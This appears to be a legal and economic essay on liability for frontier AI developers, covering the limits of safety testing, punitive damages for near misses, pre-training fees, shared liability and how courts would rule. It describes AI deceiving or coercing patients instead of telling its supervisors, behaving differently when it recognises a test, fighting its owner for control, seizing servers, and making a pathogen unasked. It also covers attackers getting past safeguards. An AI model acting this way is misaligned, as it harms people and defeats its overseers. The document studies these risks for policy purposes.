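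A weaker defence would avoid much of this problem. Courts could treat compliance as evidence of care without making it conclusive, or a legislature could protect compliant developers from punitive damages while still letting victims claim compensation. A complete defence makes more sense for a product whose tests catch nearly all serious defects, and there are good reasons to doubt that tests of frontier AI do.

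### How much a test can show

Van der Merwe and colleagues base part of their case on the claim that frontier companies can test for dangerous capabilities and install safeguards. Companies can do both, but showing that a model's safeguards almost never fail takes much more evidence than showing that the model is dangerous. If it gives testers working instructions for a weapon, one trial is enough to show the danger.

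Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of requests, and testers run n independent trials without seeing a failure. The probability of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) A thousand trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is below about 0.3%. To claim a rate below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

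Three million short questions at one cent each would cost $30,000, but three million long tasks for an AI agent at $100 each would cost $300 million. Even so, three million random requests would have a 74% chance of missing a flaw that only one request in ten million triggers. A model that handled a billion requests a day with a failure rate of one in a million would fail a thousand times a day, though most of those failures might be harmless.

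The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the ones the model will receive after release. Attackers, though, look for weaknesses, share what works and try again. Developers therefore employ "red teams", people who act as attackers and find weaknesses much faster than they could with random requests. But if a red team finds nothing, nobody can use the rule of three to work out how safe the model is, because the team's attempts are not a random sample of future attacks.

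Another problem is that models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, but if it does, even three million successful trials establish only how the model behaves in tests.

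Agents are even harder to assess because they take many steps on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Those methods could miss a serious mistake in an earlier step. No standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world, and in 2026 some agents did harm while being tested.

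The US government is in a poor position to check developers' work. Its testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to the Associated Press, it had no permanent head in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others hope it will bring the centre more attention and money. Private evaluators depend on developers, who can limit their access or stop using them. A compliance defence would depend on evaluators who could fail a model without losing their funding or access, and the United States does not yet have enough such evaluators.

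### Deployers, criminals and released weights

Developers are the cheapest cost avoiders for only some harms. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies Calabresi's idea to a broker or investment adviser that uses a general-purpose model and breaks securities law. The firm knows its legal duties and has a compliance team, so it is probably better placed than the developer to prevent the violation. The same could be true of a hospital that connects a model to its equipment without checking the results. But neither a broker nor a hospital can easily find out whether a model would help someone else make a pathogen.

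Sometimes both the developer and the deployer need to take care. Shavell's earlier proof applies to them too, so no liability rule can give both the right incentives for care and activity unless they can settle the matter by contract. The Future of Life Institute's bill would authorise joint and several liability among the companies in a model's supply chain, so victims would not have to work out which company could have prevented the harm most cheaply. This would help victims collect compensation, but a developer would sometimes pay for mistakes that a deployer could have prevented more cheaply.

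Another objection is that, in cases of criminal misuse, a literal reading of Calabresi's idea would make the criminal pay. The criminal can avoid the harm at no cost by not committing the crime, whereas the developer has to defend against an opponent who adapts to each new safeguard. But someone planning mass murder is unlikely to be deterred by a damages award and could never pay it, so holding only the criminal liable would prevent very little harm. Among the parties that liability can influence, the developer may still be the cheapest avoider.

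In 2005 the United States Congress rejected this reasoning for guns by protecting manufacturers and dealers from liability for crimes committed with their products. Weil answers that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, while AI developers can build safeguards that block harmful uses and leave most others alone. This distinction is reasonable for a request to plan a poisoning, but less convincing in cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find the same software fault.

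Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run and modify the models. After that, the developer cannot monitor how a model is used, fix a flaw in every copy or withdraw it. The developer fully controls only the decision to publish, and expecting to pay for later harm gives it a reason to decide carefully. Weil thinks courts could plausibly hold such a developer liable even if someone had modified the model somewhat before using it to do harm.

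The Future of Life Institute's bill would not treat the developer as the manufacturer if a third party had substantially altered the model. The effect of this exception depends on what counts as substantial. Users can often remove an open model's safeguards with a little further training. If courts treated this as a substantial alteration, the developer would escape liability for misuse it could easily have predicted. Otherwise, the developer might have to pay for harm caused more by someone else's training than by its own.

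### When testing cannot find the danger

Weil considers the limits of current safety methods a reason for strict liability, even though they seem to undermine the argument. It is hard to call a developer the cheapest avoider of a danger it cannot find. But under negligence, victims would bear the risks that nobody could test for, whereas under strict liability the developer would. The developer could respond by delaying release, releasing the model to fewer customers or looking for better tests. Weil thinks the responsible choice may sometimes be to hold a model back until safety techniques improve. A defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, which EU law allows in some cases, would weaken the incentive to take such precautions.

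The reply is convincing about who should bear the risk, but less so about how much the rule would change developers' behaviour. A developer acts on the probability it believes. If its engineers put the chance of the $50 billion flaw at 0.01% instead of the true 1%, its expected liability seems to be only $5 million, and neither the $100 million test nor a long delay looks worthwhile. Strict liability gives developers a reason to estimate the probability more accurately, but nobody may know how to do so. Developers may also do too little research into better tests, since competitors can copy the results.

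## Proposals to charge developers before an uncompensable catastrophe

Strict liability makes a developer pay for dangers that no test could find, but only if someone is left to sue and the developer has the money. Suppose a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $1 quadrillion (10^15 dollars) of harm, equivalent to 100 million deaths at $10 million each. The expected harm is $1 billion. A developer with $200 billion in assets can lose at most $200 billion, so its expected liability is only $200,000. Liability gives it no reason to spend more than that on preventing the disaster.

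Several writers therefore want to charge developers the full $1 billion before a catastrophe, while the developers are solvent and the courts still work. They disagree about whether the money should come from lawsuits over smaller accidents, a fee paid before training, or rival developers.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would use punitive damages to charge developers for the risk of an uncompensable catastrophe. In his main example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them instead of telling its supervisors. Those patients fall ill and sue. Compensatory damages cover their injuries, but when the developer released a system that would deceive people, it could not have been sure that the harm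 would be limited to one drug trial. Weil would have the jury add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same fault might have caused.

The jury has to set the award high enough to make up for the chance that no such case arises. Suppose the model in the example has a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit. With an award of $1 billion, the developer's expected payment would be only $50 million. To raise the expected payment to $1 billion, the jury would have to award $1 billion divided by 0.05, or $20 billion. Polinsky and Shavell had already argued that punitive damages should make up for an injurer's chance of escaping payment, and Weil applies their reasoning to a harm that has not happened.

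In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for S, the punitive damages owed to one plaintiff:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages ($1 billion in the example).
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is all the compensable harm that the developer should have expected to cause.
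- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury also reduce the uncompensable risk.
- EA is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries.

Suppose the accident with a 5% chance of happening is a drug trial that does $1 million of harm to each of 100 patients. CT is then 5% of $100 million, or $5 million. If EP equals EA, each patient receives a fifth of N, or $200 million, and together they receive the $20 billion.

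This works only if CT is a forecast. Weil defines it that way, but later in the same post he says a jury only needs to estimate how much compensable harm the system has actually done. In the example, that harm would be $100 million, which would cut the total award to $1 billion and the developer's expected payment to $50 million.

EP is an elasticity. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. Suppose half of a model's expected compensable harm comes from deceiving patients, with an elasticity of 1, and half from misreading handwritten records, with an elasticity of 0. The average is 0.5, so deceived patients receive twice the basic amount of punitive damages and the others receive none. The developer still expects to pay $1 billion in punitive damages, but all of it is for deceiving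 patients, the kind of accident that resembles the catastrophe.

N is the hardest number to find. For each route to catastrophe, Weil wants testers to estimate the chance that the model could follow it and the chance that it would do so if it could. Adding up the expected harm from these routes gives a minimum, since testers may have missed some. The jury would ask what a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or released the model. The accident could help testers decide which routes to examine, but the jury should not raise its estimate simply because the accident happened. Tests alone could rarely support a figure as low as one in a million, so the estimate would have to rely heavily on expert judgment.

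Weil's proposal also requires a threshold above which harms count as uncompensable. His paper set it at $1 trillion, but he told Filan that he would start lower, since insurance policies stop at around $10 billion. A developer that could buy $100 billion of cover would raise its own threshold to that amount. Weil has also proposed that part of the punitive damages go to an AI safety fund instead of the plaintiffs.

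He has kept working on the idea. Ramakrishnan cites a later version of the paper, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which the Oregon Law Review is due to publish in 2027. Its subtitle still pairs strict liability with punitive damages. A separate manuscript from July 2026, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, argues for strict liability.

### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a simpler formula in 2023, in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson expects many near misses for every such disaster, for example a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. After a near miss, the system's owner would be strictly liable for damages of

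D = (M + H) × F^k

H is the harm to the victims, and policymakers choose M and F in advance. The exponent k counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it worked on a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values had changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control;
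- it stole property.

With M at $1 million and F at 10, an accident that did $1 million of harm and met four conditions would cost the owner $20 billion. A fifth condition would raise that to $200 billion.

Hanson wanted a rule that people with very different estimates of the probability of extinction could accept, because it would cost little if the danger turned out to be small. Juries would not have to estimate that probability, but legislators would still need some view of the danger to choose M and F. Weil told Filan that the formula seemed fairly arbitrary. It gives all eight conditions equal weight, and several of them are matters of degree, so juries would keep much of the discretion that Hanson hoped to remove. In the example, a dispute over whether a system was "improving itself" could change the amount owed tenfold.

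### A fee before training

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes charging developers before any accident happens. Any developer that used more than a set amount of computing power would pay the government a fee for each training run, and the government would act as insurer of last resort. In the paper's example, a fee that matched the risk would be $1 billion. Trout acknowledges that even a government could not pay for extinction, so for that risk the fee would in effect be a tax.

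Weil has supported taxes on carbon emissions, but he doubts a tax would work well for AI. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, whereas two models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. He also thinks a government able to measure the danger beforehand could simply decide whether to allow a model's release.

Trout proposes a regular survey, perhaps once a year. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was. Developers would be tempted to give low estimates, so Trout would pay respondents through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. For example, if respondents expect 15% of the group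 to put a risk above one in 10,000 but 30% do, those 30% earn a bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they expect it to be more common than the group predicts. An honest answer therefore gives them the best chance of a bonus, as long as most others are honest too. Trout would also make sure that most respondents were independent experts, fine collusion, and possibly ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

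The experts surveyed could answer honestly and still be wrong. They would get little feedback, because nobody would ever learn whether one in a million had been the right figure. Trout also recommends basing the fee on computing power. Training a smaller model would then lower a developer's fee, but better safeguards would lower it only if the survey asked about them.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research. Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* that liability alone does not solve the problem of public goods, such as research that every developer can use but none wants to pay for. Trout proposes funding such research through a matching scheme called Quadratic Financing. The government adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project, squares the sum and tops up the project to that amount. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive a total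 of $16 million, whereas a project with $4 million from a single developer would get no top-up.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Under the proposal in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), payment would still come after a catastrophe, but if the developer that caused it could not pay for all the harm, all the other frontier developers would have to pay the remainder. US states already use a similar system to protect customers of insurance companies that fail.

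The developer in the earlier example has $200 billion in assets and could halve a 1% chance of $2 trillion in harm by spending $5 billion. The precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $1 billion. If four rivals with $200 billion each were liable for the rest of the harm, the precaution would also reduce their combined expected loss by $4 billion. The five companies together would just break even, so the rivals would have a reason to help pay for the precaution or press the developer to take it. Friedman suggests that they could agree on safety practices, audit one another through third parties or form a mutual insurer. He would exempt them from antitrust law if necessary.

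The developer's own incentive would not change, so the scheme would depend entirely on its rivals. Each would prefer the others to pay, and none could easily inspect a competitor's unreleased models. A formula would set each company's share using measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI, without anyone estimating the probability of a disaster. These are measures of size, so a developer that bought the $5 billion safeguard would owe the same share as before, although Friedman says the formula would reward safer companies.

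Friedman also considers whether developers would become careless if their rivals shared the bill. The simplest protection is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has used up its assets. He would consider exceptions, such as for a company close to a major safety breakthrough, and might require that company to repay its rivals later. An exception would weaken the company's reason to be careful, much as a government rescue would. In his view, though, this kind of carelessness already exists, and it is better for other AI companies to bear the cost than the public because those companies can do something about it.

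Even if the five companies shared liability, their combined assets could not cover a large enough disaster. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 16 times those assets. For the $1 quadrillion disaster, sharing liability would raise the industry's expected payment from $200,000 to $1 million, but the expected harm is $1 billion.

### Whether US courts would allow such awards

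Weil's awards would face constitutional limits. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a man had bought a new car without being told that it had been repainted, which reduced its value by $4,000. Alabama's courts awarded him $2 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court found the award grossly excessive and told courts to consider how bad the conduct was, how the award compared with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what other penalties the law set for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation and said that few awards far above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional.

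The $20 billion award in the drug trial example is 200 times the compensation. If punitive damages were limited to nine times the compensation, the jury could award only $900 million, and the developer's expected punitive damages would fall from $1 billion to $45 million.

Weil thinks a statute might help, because the Court is partly concerned that defendants have fair notice of a penalty. *Gore* also lets courts consider potential harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and almost everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe would be outside it. Trout's fee is not subject to these limits because it is not a punitive award.

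The requirement of malice or recklessness is another obstacle to punitive damages. Weil expects courts to keep it, since they did not follow Polinsky and Shavell's economic argument either. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages under existing law if it released a dangerous model and then argued that it had been unable to reduce the danger. Such conduct might meet the requirement in some cases, but it would not justify a ratio of 200 to one.

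State legislatures could remove the requirement. Weil admits that legislatures almost always limit liability when they change tort law, but he hopes that making developers pay for risk will look moderate once politicians are considering bans or pauses. He would also like legislatures to change how the law values deaths. In almost every state, damages don't include what a life was worth to the person who lost it. Taken literally, this rule puts the damages for sudden and painless human extinction at zero, because there would be no medical bills and no bereaved relatives. Weil doubts that a court would apply it that literally.

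### Whether juries could estimate the risk

Experts for each side would give the jury very different estimates of the risk. Weil accepts that jurors would often be wrong, but says their errors matter little if they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect on average.

However, errors do not cancel out when some awards are larger than the developer can pay. Suppose the right award is $200 billion and a jury is equally likely to award nothing or $400 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $200 billion would pay only $100 billion on average. Trout also expects the estimates to be ad hoc, and he suspects that developers might consider it safer to invest in lawyers than in safeguards.

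Weil's N also depends on what the developer knew or should have known. As under negligence, a company could therefore reduce what it owes by investigating less, unless the jury recognised what a proper investigation would have found.

### When there is no small accident first

A developer might prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil's formula gives some protection against this. If the developer halved the chance of the drug trial accident to 2.5% and left the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the correct award would double to $40 billion, and its expected punitive damages would stay at $1 billion. But a jury would have to know that the chance had fallen. And once the chance fell below 0.5%, the award would exceed the $200 billion the developer has, so preventing more small accidents would save it money. If it prevented all of them, it would owe nothing. Weil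 told Filan that this worries him.

Some dangerous systems might never cause small accidents. Filan raised the case of a very capable system that either behaves well or does serious harm without getting caught. Weil replied that the proposal needs only a good chance of a near miss before the disaster, and that developers who expected to pay might prevent the near misses too. He imagines a system that cheats people online to gain resources, takes over a server and is then shut down. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make accidents like this more plausible, though they do not show that every route to catastrophe would produce a smaller accident first. Weil accepts that other policies would have to deal with dangers that give no warning. Trout's fee would still apply to those dangers if the experts he surveyed had thought of them.

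### Awards that bankrupt the developer

A developer with $200 billion could pay a $20 billion award. But if its model had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing the $1 quadrillion disaster, the correct award would be $20 trillion. With a 5% chance of a lawsuit, its expected punitive damages can't exceed 5% of its assets, or $10 billion. They reach that limit at a risk of one in 100,000 and don't increase for greater risks. So Weil's proposal works for fairly small risks but fails for the largest ones because, as with ordinary liability, a developer can't pay more than it has. A fee before training could take up to the full $200 billion, which would cover the expected harm from risks of up to one in 5,000.

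Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would work better than strict liability for companies facing bankruptcy. Under negligence, a company's lawyers could tell its managers that better testing and safeguards might save the company in court, an argument they could not make under strict liability.

Weil's answer is to require developers to carry insurance, which he proposes alongside punitive damages. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he argues that this is better than letting developers choose their own safety auditors, because an insurer would have its own money at stake. But California, New York and some other states do not let insurers cover punitive damages, so they would have to change their laws before the insurance could support that part of his proposal.

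### The loss of useful models

Like strict liability, Weil's damages and Trout's fee don't count benefits to people other than the developer, so both could stop releases that would do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that can carry out cyberattacks but helps defenders even more, so society might gain if the developer let anyone download it.

One blogger who replied to Hanson, in a post also called *Foom Liability*, at first thought the proposal came close to a total ban on artificial general intelligence. He later came to support it as a modest improvement on any likely pause or ban, and suggested that the most ambitious laboratories carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. The number of useful models these charges would stop depends heavily on the estimate of the risk. If a jury or a panel of experts put the chance of catastrophe at one in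 100,000 when it was really one in a million, the model in the example would have to earn $10 billion to be worth releasing.

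## What courts would probably decide under existing law

Weil, Hanson and Trout all want rules that no American court yet applies. If a catastrophe happened now, the victims would have to rely on ordinary tort law. Suppose a man with some training in biology gets past the safeguards of a frontier model that its developer offers online. For several weeks the model helps him solve problems in growing a pathogen, which he then releases in an American city. It kills 3,000 people, and their families sue the developer.

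No court has decided a case like this. The families would probably have a real chance of winning a negligence claim if the developer's safeguards were worse than its competitors', but a poor chance if they had to rely on strict liability. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, warns developers that misuse by other people exposes them to significant liability, but adds that states may differ greatly in how they treat such misuse.

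### Duty and breach

To win in negligence, the families must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the deaths and that the law compensates their losses. Ramakrishnan calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. But judges can rule that no duty exists in a whole category of cases, which ends a lawsuit before a jury hears it. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers have a driving licence. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), California's Supreme Court ruled that employers had no duty to stop workers from taking COVID-19 home to their families. The court accepted that such infections were foreseeable but worried about the number of possible claims. A developer whose model had helped to start an epidemic would cite the case.

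The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that liability should apply only to specific applications, never to the underlying models. Ramakrishnan considers that position indefensible in both law and policy, though he thinks judges may have to limit the duty in cases of misuse. For example, he doubts that any court would or should make a developer pay simply for releasing a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet. That case is very different from one in which a model helps someone with a pathogen for weeks.

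The jury would decide breach by asking what a reasonably careful developer would have done. It would hear how the company had tested the model's knowledge of biology, whether the company monitored accounts for suspicious requests, and what its competitors did. RAND expects developers that fall short of the industry's leading safety practices to face substantially more liability. The families would have a strong case if the developer's staff had warned that its biology filter was easy to get around, but they would probably lose if the filter was the best in the industry.

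Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether negligence law can deal with the developer with the best filter. In his July 2026 manuscript, Weil argues that negligence depends only on the precautions taken, so it cannot deal with dangers that current science cannot predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also looked for a lawsuit in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

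The drug case would help these families less than it seems to, because a model with millions of ordinary users is not so harmful that nobody should use it. The families would have to persuade the jury that the model's total benefits did not justify releasing it.

### Whether the model made the difference

The families also have to show that the attack would probably have failed if the developer had been careful. Suppose the attacker had a 20% chance of succeeding with textbooks and search engines and a 30% chance with the model. Of every 30 attacks that succeeded with the model's help, 20 would have succeeded anyway, so the model probably did not cause this attack to succeed. To meet the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", the families need evidence that the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success.

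The attacker's conversations with the model would be the best evidence of whether it helped him, since they would record where he was stuck and what got him past it. The developer could still argue that a competitor's model, or one he could have downloaded for free, would have given him the same help.

### The attacker's crime

Even if the model did make the difference, the developer can argue that the attacker's decision to commit mass murder broke the chain of causation. The leading precedent concerns the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, in which terrorists killed six people with a bomb made partly from fertiliser. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the building, sued the fertiliser manufacturers, alleging that they could cheaply have made their ammonium nitrate impossible to detonate by mixing in 5–10% of another fertiliser. The process had been free for anyone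 to use since 1985, and several European countries already restricted fertilisers that could explode.

In *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, Judge Roth (1999), writing for a federal appeals court, assumed that all of this was true and still upheld the dismissal of the case without a trial. The court reasoned that the fertiliser was harmless until the terrorists mixed it with other chemicals, and that manufacturers had no duty to prevent a criminal use so foreign to the product's purpose. It also found that the attack was not foreseeable, because the Port Authority could point only to an accidental explosion 50 years earlier, one American bombing almost 30 years earlier and scattered attacks abroad. The terrorists' crime was therefore a superseding cause, a later act that relieves earlier parties of responsibility. Another appeals court had already reached the same result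 for the fertiliser in the Oklahoma City bombing.

The developer in the example would have more trouble with each of these arguments. Its model gave help specific to the weapon, which the attacker did not have to transform into something dangerous. The attack was also easier to foresee. In 2023, AI companies promised the White House to test whether their models could help people develop weapons. As Ramakrishnan recounts, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them had reached that point.

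Even if no such attack had ever happened, the developer would find it hard to call the danger theoretical when most of the industry tests for it and publishes the results. Under New Jersey law as Roth applied it, foreseeability depends on the general experience of the industry, and one manufacturer's private fears do not count.

The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises the common law in works called Restatements, which courts often follow. Under its second Restatement of Torts, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because of the chance that someone would commit that crime. This rule would help the families, because the main reason to put a biology filter on a model is that someone might use the model for an attack.

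People injured by the same bomb sued the Port Authority itself for leaving its public car park open to attack. Its own police superintendent had reported in 1984 that the car park was vulnerable to a car bomb, according to Quimbee's *Nash v. Port Authority of New York and New Jersey*, a summary of the case. In 2005 a jury assigned 68% of the fault to the Port Authority and 32% to the terrorists, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2008, as JURIST's *New York court hears appeal on liability for 1993 World Trade Center* (2011) reported. New York's highest court later ruled that the Port Authority was immune because it had been acting in a governmental capacity, ASIS International's *Port Authority Immune from Liability for 1993 WTC Bombing* (2012) explains. A private developer has no such immunity. The comparison is imperfect, since building owners owe special duties to the people they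 let in, and the developer had no relationship with the 3,000 victims.

The families' chances would be worse if the attacker had downloaded the model's weights and trained away its safeguards. In a New York case that Roth relied on, someone had removed a machine's safety guards, and the court ruled that the manufacturer was not responsible for the resulting injury, even if the change was foreseeable. Under New Jersey law, a manufacturer may be liable for injuries caused by alterations it could reasonably have foreseen. The same release could therefore make a developer liable in New Jersey but not in New York, unless courts decide that a rule about machine parts does not suit software.

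One of the three judges in the fertiliser case agreed with the result but warned in a separate opinion that the precedent rested on a "slender and temporal reed", because it depended on nobody having foreseen the crime. He thought experience and the failure to use available safeguards might in time create new duties for manufacturers. On that reasoning, victims' families would have a stronger case after a second AI-assisted attack than after the first.

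### Which losses count

Suppose the families win and receive an average of $5 million per death, or $15 billion in total. A developer with $200 billion in assets could pay that. But an epidemic would also close businesses, cancel flights and keep people at home, and the developer would owe very little for those losses. Courts generally refuse to award damages in negligence for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury to the plaintiff or damage to the plaintiff's property. They fear that a single accident could otherwise lead to endless claims. In 2019, California's Supreme Court ruled against local businesses that had lost customers when a huge leak at a gas storage site led thousands of residents to move out.

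If closures and quarantines cost $200 billion, the developer would pay $15 billion of the $215 billion in total harm, or about 7%. This weakens its reason to take care just as limited assets would, even though the developer is solvent.

### Contracts with deployers

The attacker in the example dealt with the developer directly, but many people reach a model through another company's product. Commercial software contracts often limit what the supplier owes its customer to roughly a year's fees, and many also require the customer to reimburse the supplier for claims arising from the customer's use. These terms do not bind the victims, who never signed them, so they affect only which company ultimately bears the loss. If a developer paid $15 billion and then demanded reimbursement from a start-up with $50 million, it would recover at most $50 million.

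A deployer's mistakes can protect the developer from liability more effectively than a contract can. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient who is then misdiagnosed. He finds it hard to believe that a court would hold the original developer liable unless the developer had reason to expect the university to be careless.

### Whether a model is a product

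If a model is a product, the families could also sue for a defect without proving that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. The first court to rule on an AI model treated it as a product, but other courts need not follow that ruling. Developers would cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which a federal appeals court held that the information in a book was not a product. Two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A model that explains how to grow a pathogen also provides information, but it is software that the developer designed to respond in certain ways.

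Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so the families would have to argue that its design was defective. Courts in many states weigh a design's risks against its benefits and ask whether a reasonable alternative was available. The families might propose a model that was never trained on dangerous virology papers, or one with a second system to block dangerous answers. The jury would then hear much the same evidence as in a negligence case.

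Under another test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is stricter for developers, but it does not suit the example, because the only consumer was the attacker and the model did what he wanted. Product liability also usually requires a commercial sale or supply. Ramakrishnan points out that it would therefore not cover many open-weight releases, stolen models or models that developers use only internally.

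### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

Weil's preferred route is the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, under which the developer's care would not matter. The second Restatement lists six factors for courts to weigh:

- whether the activity carries a high degree of risk;
- whether any harm is likely to be great;
- whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk;
- how uncommon the activity is;
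- whether it is unsuitable for the place where it happens;
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The families would have a strong case on the size of the harm and could argue that no safeguard is reliable. Location has little relevance to software. The developer would describe everything else its model does to show the value of the activity.

The third Restatement, whose relevant part was published in 2010, is less favourable to plaintiffs. The activity must create a highly significant risk even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and someone who releases a pathogen is not taking reasonable care. The activity must also not be in common usage. Only a few companies train frontier models, but under the commentary an activity can be common even if few parties engage in it, such as when one company supplies a town's electricity. By that standard, releasing general-purpose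 AI models probably already counts as common.

Courts have also refused to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous things. The commentary attributes the danger of guns to their improper use rather than their sale, and Oregon's Supreme Court took a similar view in *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985). Some scholars would therefore limit strict liability to a model's abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that can attack a power grid by itself might qualify, but he asks how a judge should classify one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. Legislatures could overcome all these obstacles by declaring particular capabilities subject to strict liability, but an American court probably would not do so on its own.

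### If the model acts on its own

Now suppose nobody intended any harm. A commercial laboratory uses the model as an agent to run its experiments. Without being told to, the model orders genetic material and uses the laboratory's machines to produce a pathogen, which escapes and kills 3,000 people.

The developer can no longer blame a criminal, because the law does not treat the model as a person whose decision could break the chain of causation. California has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The developer could still blame the laboratory for failing to supervise the model, but the families could sue both.

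Proving carelessness might be easier too. Under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from an accident that does not normally happen without it, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend this to "behavioral malfunctions". Under this proposal, if a model did something that would be a crime for a human, or that plainly violated what society expects of it, the jury could find the developer negligent without further proof. A stronger version would make the developer prove it had been careful. No court has adopted either version for AI, though both build on existing law.

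Product liability also suits this case better, because a laboratory does not expect its software to make pathogens without being asked. Strict liability for dangerous activities is more plausible too, because the danger comes from the model itself, but the families would still have to show that the activity was uncommon.

Ramakrishnan identifies a gap in the law where an autonomous model causes only financial loss. If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer generally has no claim under existing negligence law, because the developer had no duty to protect them from purely economic harm. A human agent who did the same would have committed a tort. He would require developers to take care not to release agents that commit acts that would be torts or crimes if a person did them.

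### Victims in Europe

If the pathogen killed people in the European Union, their families could sue under Directive 2024/2853. It replaces a 1985 product liability law and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products. Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law, and Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025. If a state is late, victims there cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. They would have to use existing national law, which courts would interpret in line with the directive as far as they could.

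The directive settles the question that American courts have left open: software is a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer does not supply it as part of a commercial activity. Victims need not prove carelessness. They must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes each of the disputed steps easier:

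- Once victims have shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the developer withholds that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The court presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
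- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, victims need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

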